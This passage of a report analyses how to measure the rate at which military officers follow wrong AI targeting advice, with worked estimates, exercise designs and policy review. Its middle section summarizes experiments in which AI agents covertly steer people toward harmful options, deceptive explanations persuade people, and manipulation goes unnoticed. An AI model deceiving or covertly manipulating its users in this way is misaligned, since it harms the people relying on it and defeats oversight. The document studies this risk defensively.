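Suppose the analyst passes 30 out of 100 seeded errors. If the lawyer stops 21 of those 30, nine errors get through, and the lawyer's catch rate is the 70% assumed in the independent calculation. If the lawyer stops only three, 27 get through. To test whether the lawyer is relying on the analyst, the headquarters could hide the analyst's approval from the lawyer in a random half of cases. If the lawyer caught more errors in that half, trust in the analyst would be part of the problem. If the lawyer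 caught equally few, the shared data and shared screen would be likelier causes.

Wartime records could also provide some evidence, if reviewers wrote down why they rejected a nomination and what source they used. If a lawyer stopped a strike on a truck full of timber because of an intercepted call, that would be a clear case of a reviewer stopping an error from being passed on. Counting objections would not be enough, because some of the trucks that lawyers spared may have been launchers.

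## Do measured error rates apply if the wrong advice is deliberate?

The experiments measured how people treat advice that they take to be honest. The wartime errors described earlier had ordinary causes, such as outdated files and misclassified radar tracks, but a system could also give wrong advice because an intruder has tampered with it or because its training has given it aims its users do not share. A headquarters that wants to know how much harm a system could do also needs to know whether people would still follow its advice at the measured rate if the errors were deliberate.

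US courts have considered a related kind of influence. In September, the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The judges were concerned that the company might stop Claude from performing military tasks, not that Claude would mislead officers, and a California judge had ruled against the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

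An officer cannot see why a recommendation is wrong, so intent alone does not change how often officers follow it. In many of the earlier experiments, the researchers had planted the errors deliberately, and participants responded only to what they saw on the screen. But intent can affect which recommendations are wrong and how convincing they are, and either could make officers follow wrong recommendations more often.

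### Why one officer can have several following rates

Suppose a system labels 100 trucks. A second drone is watching 80 of them, and the officer follows a wrong label on one of those 10% of the time. For the other 20, the officer has only a blurred image and follows a wrong label 60% of the time. If errors are equally likely on every truck, the officer follows 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of wrong labels on average. If all the errors are on the trucks with blurred images, the officer follows 60% of them, despite being just as careful.

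Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a difference of this kind. They asked psychology students two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When students got no feedback on their answers, the model won them over on 89% of the questions they had been least sure about. On the questions they had been surest about and had answered correctly, it won them over 44% of the time. (The model was right on some of the questions behind the 89%, but that made no clear difference.)

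The model's influence differed much less than these rates suggest, because unsure people often change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance on the least certain answers and 3% on the most certain. Subtracting these baselines leaves about 49 and 41 percentage points. However, they calculated the baselines with a formula based on each person's stated confidence, without measuring a group that reconsidered without advice.

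Accidental errors may not be spread evenly either. A vision model may well fail on the same blurred images that people misread. The officer would then follow more than 20% of its accidental errors, and the gap between accidental and deliberate errors would be smaller than in the truck example.

Deliberate errors could also fall on the recommendations that move the most units. An officer who follows 20% of wrong recommendations, and would have given none of those orders unaided, wrongly commits an average of 0.2 batteries per wrong recommendation if each concerns one battery, and 2.4 if each concerns twelve.

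### A good record followed by a wrong answer

Jones and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to a trusted system that starts to mislead people. For each of 420 students, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. The fifth was the question the student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI supported the wrong answer. About half the students discussed each question with the AI, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming its answer. The table shows how many gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

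| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students were about three times as likely to follow the wrong advice after a good record as after a bad one. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Officers seldom learn soon afterward whether a target was labeled correctly, so the figures without feedback may describe them better.

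Feedback can also make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Students who had learned that the AI was right four times gave up their own right answer in 67% of conversations, compared with 38% for students whose AI had the same record but who got no feedback. An army that confirms a good system's successes to its officers could make them more likely to follow it when it is wrong. The flight-simulation finding that people caught fewer faults when reliability stayed constant is consistent with this.

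However, people may trust a system even without a good record. In the fourth experiment, with 263 decision-makers recruited online, the language model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about specialists. An image analyst with ten years' experience might be much harder to persuade about a launcher than a student is about a physics puzzle. The participants also had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and all five conversations took place in one sitting.

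These rates are not clearly higher than those for unintended errors. The dermatology physicians gave up 35% of their right answers when a language model made an unintended error, close to the 38% here. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but these figures are not evidence that people follow wrong advice more readily when it is deliberate.

### Hidden aims and misleading explanations

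In a randomized trial, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help them, while others had instructions to steer them covertly toward a harmful option.

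In the personal conflicts, participants shifted toward a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with a hidden-aim agent and 12.8% with the helpful one. This difference of about 30 percentage points is a medium-to-large effect (Cohen's h = 0.68). For purchases, the paper's results section reports 61.4% with the hidden-aim agent and 28.3% with the helpful one, while its abstract reports 62.3% and 35.8%, so the hidden aim added about 26 to 33 points. Giving the hidden-aim agent established psychological tactics as well did not significantly increase the number of harmful shifts.

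The helpful agent is a useful baseline because any harm it did was accidental. But these percentages are out of all decisions, not just those where the advice was bad, and the helpful agent presumably gave far less bad advice. The trial therefore shows that an agent with a hidden aim does more harm overall, but not that people are more likely to follow a deliberate error than an accidental one.

Most participants failed to notice the difference. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those with the simpler hidden-aim agent called it helpful, compared with 98% of those with the agent that was actually helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about one.

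Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which GPT-3, an early language model, labeled news headlines and trivia statements as true or false. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw a reason for it. Wrong labels changed people's beliefs more when they came with a misleading reason, and misleading reasons were more persuasive than honest ones. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected.

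Jones and colleagues also found that, across all their conditions, 42% of students gave up their right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint. If a headquarters measures how often analysts follow a system that marks trucks with yellow boxes on a map, that rate could therefore be much too low for a language model that discusses the same trucks with an analyst.

### How persuasive are language models?

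In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations moved students' confidence by an average of 39 points. Most persuasion studies find smaller effects. The paper cites typical shifts of 5 to 15 percentage points in how strongly people agree with a claim, often on political or social questions. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because the AI always disagreed with the student on the final question, which left more room for change. In the earlier conversations without feedback, where the AI agreed with the student half the time, the average shift was 23 points.

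Findings also differ on whether AI is more persuasive than humans. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people in experiments. But Jones and colleagues found that when the advisor argued for a false answer to the last question, language models succeeded 63% of the time and humans 33%. The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge of the subject, so an experienced intelligence officer might do better.

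People may also say they agree with advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they split the money. How much to give is a matter of preference, so this doesn't show that an officer would resist a false label. But it is a reason not to assume that a change in an officer's stated confidence would change their orders.

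### What works against deliberate wrong advice

Advice has to stay plausible to the people who receive it, and many of those in a headquarters are specialists. Danry and colleagues found that explanations were less credible when their reasoning did not support the conclusion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who had the right answer were harder to talk out of it when they were more confident. Their statistical model predicts that a language model would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident to give up the right answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident.

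Some false answers were hard even for the AI to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its ten-day size. The answer is day nine, and a model that had to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. Newer models may be more persistent. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer to a question that the researchers kept for the fourth. GPT-5, which they used in the fourth, never gave up in 702 conversations.

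Independent sources can contradict wrong advice, but only in the cases they cover. If the headquarters sends a second drone to ten of the 20 trucks with blurred images, the officer's average rate of following wrong advice falls from 20% to 15%. The highest rate remains 60%, for the ten trucks still without a second source.

People also lose trust after they see errors. Ibrahim and colleagues list this among the causes of algorithm aversion, a term they trace to 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, language models that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people on the last question, compared with 55% for those that had been right only half the time. A system that often and visibly misled officers would therefore lose much of its influence.

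This protection depends on people learning about the errors and acting on what they learn. In the first experiment, students who had seen the AI get four answers wrong rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. When they were unsure of their own answer to a final question, they still adopted the AI's answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% by chance.

One disastrous order may also prompt an inquiry, as the strike on the school in Minab did. If each wrong order had a 20% chance of leading investigators to the cause, they would find it after five wrong orders on average. An inquiry can therefore limit how long a system misleads people, but it cannot prevent the first wrong order.

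Investigators would also have to distinguish deliberate errors from accidents. The students in Jones and colleagues' study could not do this. After an AI had misled them every time, they rated "it made mistakes" and "someone told it to argue for wrong answers" as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Military investigators would have logs and far more time. But if they wrongly blamed a deliberate error on an outdated file, they might correct the file and leave the system in use.

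### What an estimator can report

Analysts can treat the rate at which people follow accidentally wrong advice as one scenario and report a separate upper bound for deliberately wrong advice. The safest bound is the worst-case reach, which assumes everyone follows the advice.

A lower figure is more informative but less certain. The estimator could use the rate at which officers follow wrong labels in the cases where they do worst, the trucks with blurred images, which is 60%. If the officer followed 12 of 20 wrong labels in that test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 81%, so 81% would be the more cautious number to report. Using 81% still assumes that deliberate errors would be no more convincing than the ones in the test.

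Averaging the results for accidental and deliberate errors would hide the danger of deliberate ones. Suppose an officer has authority over twelve batteries and would give none of the wrong orders unaided. If the officer follows 20% of accidental wrong recommendations, a wrong recommendation to move all twelve has an expected reach of 2.4 batteries and a worst case of twelve. If an analyst guesses there is a 1% chance the system is compromised, and assumes the officer would then follow every wrong recommendation, the weighted average is 2.5. This is barely more than the figure for accidents alone, and it depends on a guess.

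## How could the influence be estimated for a particular headquarters?

An estimator does not need to know how the AI system works inside. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every output of the system and everyone who receives it.
2. Record which units each recipient may task, and check what the system can command by itself.
3. Measure how often wrong recommendations become orders.
4. Adjust for reviewers who rely on the same source.
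5. Report the direct reach, the expected indirect reach and an upper bound side by side.

If a headquarters receives 400 recommendations a day and 1% are wrong, it receives four wrong recommendations a day. At the rates found in earlier experiments, these would lead to between 0.3 and 2.6 wrong orders a day. That range is too wide to be of much use, so the headquarters has to run its own test.

### Outputs, recipients and units

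Suppose the recipients are the two officers from the earlier example. The first may task 12 batteries and the second may task eight. They share four, so there are 16 in all. Of the 400 recommendations, 300 go to the first officer, and each proposes a strike by one battery. The other 100 go to the second officer, and each proposes moving two batteries.

The list should also include outputs that nobody approves, such as the labels on a video feed and the shared map, and people who hear the system's output secondhand in a briefing. The staff can find these by tracing the information behind each order from one day back to its source. A map has no approval log, so to measure its influence the staff would have to plant an error in it during an exercise and check how the error affects the resulting orders.

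The permission graph gives the system's direct reach. Here, the system can write only to the two officers' screens, so its direct reach is zero batteries.

The 1% error rate also needs evidence. If investigators check one day's 400 recommendations and find four errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.5%, or about one to ten wrong recommendations a day.

### Rates borrowed from experiments

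Three of the earlier results give very different estimates: those from Kahn and colleagues' cadets, Rovira and colleagues' targeting simulation, and the 1999 experiment with students.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Wrong orders a day | Batteries wrongly tasked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Targeting simulation | 19% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Students, 1999 | 65% | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The wrong orders are the rate times four. An average recommendation tasks 1.25 batteries, but the last column is slightly lower than that implies because it counts a battery once even if it gets two wrong orders in a day. (It assumes that errors are spread evenly over the batteries and that the officers decide independently.)

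The three rates are not strictly comparable. The 8% leaves out cadets who had already made the AI's mistake, the 19% is a net loss of accuracy, and the 65% counts every wrong directive that students obeyed.

Much of the disagreement comes from these definitions. If we count every decision that matched the wrong advice, the cadets' rate is about 31% and the rate in the targeting simulation is at most 30%. Either rate would mean about 1.2 wrong orders a day, and the largest estimate would be about twice the smallest instead of eight times. But many of those 1.2 orders would have been wrong even without the system.

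The wider literature has no better rate to use. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI.

### Four ways to measure the rate

| Method | Cost | Main bias | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval logs | Cheap to keep, expensive to check | They omit what officers would have ordered alone | Officers may fear punishment for honest entries |
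| Recording a judgment before the advice | Perhaps 30 seconds a case | Judging first changes how people use the advice | The delay could cost lives in an urgent case |
| Seeded errors | Exercise days, and staff to invent believable errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Exercises only, since someone may act on them |
| Randomly withheld advice | Software changes and many cases | Officers may search harder when the screen is empty | No withholding of safety warnings |

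Estimating the influence from approval logs takes more work than it seems to, because someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong. At a 1% error rate, investigators would have to check about 6,000 recommendations to find 60 wrong ones. That is 15 days of output, including the recommendations that officers rejected. The investigators also need evidence from outside the system. Kahn and colleagues, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because it trusted a faulty accounting system. A headquarters could make the same kind of mistake if it checks a system's recommendations against the system's own data.

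Recording the officers' own judgments first would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day for all 400 recommendations, at 30 seconds each. Sampling one in ten would take 20 minutes. In a month, the sample would contain 1,200 first judgments, but only about 12 would concern wrong recommendations. It would therefore give a good estimate of how often officers change their minds, but a poor estimate of how often wrong recommendations change their minds. Judging first may also lower the rate being measured, since the trainee teachers who judged first copied far fewer misleading recommendations. If so, the result would apply only to a headquarters where officers always judge first.

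Seeded errors solve the shortage of wrong recommendations. If the exercise staff plant four a day, they have 60 after 15 days, and the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 1% to 2%. Planting all 60 in one day would probably make the officers suspicious, because about one recommendation in six would be wrong.

The staff should plant errors in the same places where real errors begin. If they change only the label on the officer's screen, anyone who looks at the file will catch the error. An error is much harder to catch when the label, the map and the briefing all rely on the same outdated file, which is closer to what seems to have happened at Minab.

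The best way to find out what officers would do without the advice is to withhold some of it at random, as in the trial of the pretrial risk score that Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed. In a headquarters, the software would hide a random 5% of its recommendations, or 20 a day, and keep a private record of them. Researchers could then check whether the officers ordered the same things on their own.

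Suppose that after 30 days the officers have ordered 60% of the actions recommended to them and 25% of the 600 actions whose recommendations were hidden. Seeing a recommendation then raised the chance of an order by 35 percentage points, give or take about four. But only about six of the 600 hidden recommendations would have been wrong, so we would learn almost nothing from this experiment about the influence of wrong advice.

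Hiding a recommendation also affects how an officer handles the others, because the officer has more time for each. Researchers could instead turn the system off for whole shifts chosen at random, though they would need many shifts to get a precise estimate.

Randomly withholding recommendations raises a more serious ethical problem here than it did in the courts, because a withheld recommendation might have stopped an attack on friendly troops. In wartime, it is defensible only for low-risk advice that nobody knows to be helpful, such as the order in which to make routine deliveries. For strikes, researchers should use exercises or replay old cases.

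The most useful design for wrong advice combines the last two methods. In an exercise, the staff write 60 cases, each with a wrong recommendation. A random half of the participating teams see the recommendations, and the other half get the same cases without them. Suppose the first group gives wrong orders in 12 of the 60 cases (20%) and the second in three (5%). The first group followed the wrong advice 20% of the time, but the advice caused only 15 percentage points of that. The headquarters should therefore expect the four wrong recommendations it receives each day to cause 0.6 wrong orders, rather than the 0.8 that the 20% rate would imply.

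### Counting errors at the end of the chain

In that exercise, the researchers count an error only if it becomes a final order after the analyst, the lawyer and the commander have all seen it. The researchers then don't need to adjust separately for reviewers who rely on the same source, provided the errors were planted in that source.

Some headquarters will have results only for each reviewer separately. If the targeting officer passes 20% of wrong recommendations and the lawyer passes 30%, the estimate is between 0.24 and 0.8 wrong orders a day, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Without evidence that the reviewers use different sources, the estimator should report both figures.

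### What 60 seeded errors can establish

With a result of 12 in 60, the true following rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. The 15-point difference between the two groups is even less certain, with a range of about 3 to 27 points, because chance affects both groups.

A perfect score leaves doubt as well. Suppose the officers catch all 60. If their true following rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

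p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

A headquarters whose officers follow none of 60 seeded errors could still have a true failure rate of about 5%. That would mean 0.2 wrong orders a day, or about six a month. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives roughly this upper limit. If the officers follow even one of the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%.

Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 seeded errors with no failures. At four errors a day, that is 75 days of exercises, which few headquarters could spare. Several headquarters could pool their results, but only if their officers, software and procedures were similar.

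These calculations treat every error as a separate trial. If six officers see ten errors each, and one officer follows all ten while the others follow none, the rate is 17%, but it depends almost entirely on which officers were tested. Testing ten officers on six errors each would be better than testing two on thirty each. Participation should also be routine, because people who volunteer for a test may not be typical of those who don't. Only 236 of the 529 cadets whom Kahn and colleagues invited completed the survey.

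### If all 400 recommendations are wrong

Suppose an update damages the model, and every recommendation is wrong for a day. Multiplying by the same three rates gives 32, 76 and 260 wrong orders. None of these figures is reliable, because a following rate describes how people respond to errors in one mix of good and bad advice, and now all the advice is bad.

If the errors are visible, the officers should stop using the system long before the 400th. If they switch it off after catching ten errors, and their following rate is r, they will on average have followed 10 × r ÷ (1 − r) wrong recommendations by then. That is about one at the cadets' rate, two at the rate from the targeting simulation and 19 at the students' rate, far fewer than multiplication gives.

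But the officers have to notice that something is unusual. If they normally reject 40 good recommendations a day, ten more rejections will not alarm anyone. A rule for switching off the system would have to respond to a jump in rejections, such as 14 in the first 40 recommendations when four is normal.

Multiplication can also give a figure that is far too low. If all 400 recommendations are wrong because the shared map is two kilometers off, they will agree with the map, the briefings and one another. The officers might follow nearly all of them, and there would be no burst of rejections to reveal the problem. The number of wrong orders could therefore range from about one to 400, depending on whether the errors share a source that everyone trusts.

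The same problem affects the 1% figure. Four errors every day and 120 errors on one day of a month produce the same average, but the second pattern is much harder to predict from a test that plants a few errors at a time.

For such a day, the estimator should report the upper bound. If the officers followed all 400 recommendations, they would give 500 assignments to only 16 batteries, so counting the assignments would exaggerate how much of the force was affected.

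### The finished estimate

| Quantity | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 0 batteries | Permission graph |
| Expected indirect reach of wrong advice | 0.7 batteries a day (0.1 to 1.3) | Exercise with 60 seeded errors |
| Upper bound | 16 batteries | List of what each recipient may task |

The middle figure uses the 15-point effect of wrong advice. Its range covers only the uncertainty in the exercise's results. If the system's error rate were 2.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would rise from 0.7 to 1.8 batteries a day. The estimate also assumes that officers treat strikes and moves alike. A headquarters could test them separately, but with only 15 seeded errors for moves, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 4% to 48%.

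Wrong advice is only a small part of the system's influence. If the withholding experiment found the 35-point effect, the system would add a net 175 battery assignments a day (0.35 × 500), nearly all of them following correct recommendations. A commander should use the 175 to judge how much the headquarters depends on the system, and the 0.7 if the concern is mistakes.

### Would the rate hold outside the exercise?

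Officers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the measured rate is likely to be too low. The exercise staff can reduce this effect by telling everyone that planted errors are possible but not when they will appear. They can also run the test during exercises held for another purpose, so that the officers are as busy as normal.

Comparing how often officers catch planted and real errors gives some idea of the remaining bias. If they catch 80% of planted errors but only half of the real errors that investigators later find, the planted errors are too easy or the officers are too alert. If the headquarters keeps planting errors in every exercise, some of the extra care may become a habit, which would be useful even though it complicates the measurement.

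The rate will also drift as the model and the officers' trust in it change. Kahn and colleagues describe similar problems with Tesla's driver assistance. After trying it in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed highway exits while absorbed in emails or calls. When Tesla changed the software of two million cars in 2023 to keep drivers attentive, it provided notes about the update but no training. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Officers could do the same when a less capable model replaces a better one in a familiar interface.

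A following rate therefore needs a date and a model version. The headquarters should repeat the test after every major update, and at intervals even if nothing has changed. Research offers little guidance on how long these intervals should be, since Raees and Papangelis found that few studies track how people's reliance changes over time.

Repeated tests of 60 errors each will detect only large changes. If the true rate doubled from 20% to 40%, two such tests would show a clear difference about 70% of the time. They would usually miss a rise from 20% to 30%, even though that rise would increase the expected number of wrong orders by half.

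### The cost of a lower rate

An officer who rejects every recommendation has a following rate of zero, so officers may start to reject good advice if a commander rewards only low rates.

In the example, 396 of the 400 daily recommendations are good and four are wrong. Suppose new training lowers the share of wrong recommendations that officers follow from 20% to 10%, which prevents 0.4 wrong orders a day. If the training also raises the share of good recommendations that officers reject from 5% to 10%, the headquarters loses about 20 more good orders a day, or about 50 for every wrong order prevented.

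That might still be worthwhile. A wrong strike can kill a family, while a good target that an officer rejects may still be there an hour later. For an ammunition delivery to a battery under attack, a wrong rejection could do more harm than a wrong approval. The exercise should therefore include correct recommendations that are as hard to judge as the seeded errors, and the headquarters should report how often officers reject the correct ones.

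Some methods help people tell good advice from bad, rather than making them more suspicious of all of it. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately when they got a second opinion or when the design made them think about the problem before accepting an answer. Neither showing the AI's uncertainty nor explaining its answer with examples had an effect. Given the trainee teachers' results, a headquarters could reasonably start by having officers make their own judgment before they see the advice.

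### Do current rules ask for a measured rate?

The main American, multinational and UN texts call for training, testing and human judgment, but the provisions described here do not require anyone to measure how often people follow wrong advice.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyzes intelligence or recommends targets. On that reading, a headquarters can use the advisory system in our example without having to meet the directive's requirements for weapons.

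Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. They propose that one named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended using force, that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that the systems keep logs people can read. They also recommend testing the systems under time pressure, mainly to check whether the AI does what its operators intend. These changes would be useful, and the logs would make a following rate easier to measure. But a headquarters could comply with the review requirement without learning what share of errors its reviewers catch.

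Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the declaration says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A country can meet this standard by holding a course, without checking whether the course reduced wrong orders. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their course.

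The UN talks have come closer. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, train their operators, and "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The May 2025 version had asked for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. Detecting it would have required some kind of measurement, but the December draft dropped the word "detect".

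By July 2026, the draft also required the weapons' functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. A military could use such tests to measure how operators respond to errors, although the reliability requirement itself concerns the machine.

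These texts are about weapons that can attack without human intervention. The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. An advisory system does not seem to fit this description if an officer must approve every strike.

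The boundary is less clear for networks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, argues that the wording could include sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that helps a missile battery if the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, software that advises officers in one headquarters and supplies targets to another headquarters' autonomous drone might need a legal review as part of the drone. That review would not necessarily examine how the officers respond to the software's advice.

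States have not agreed to turn the report into a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are still undecided.
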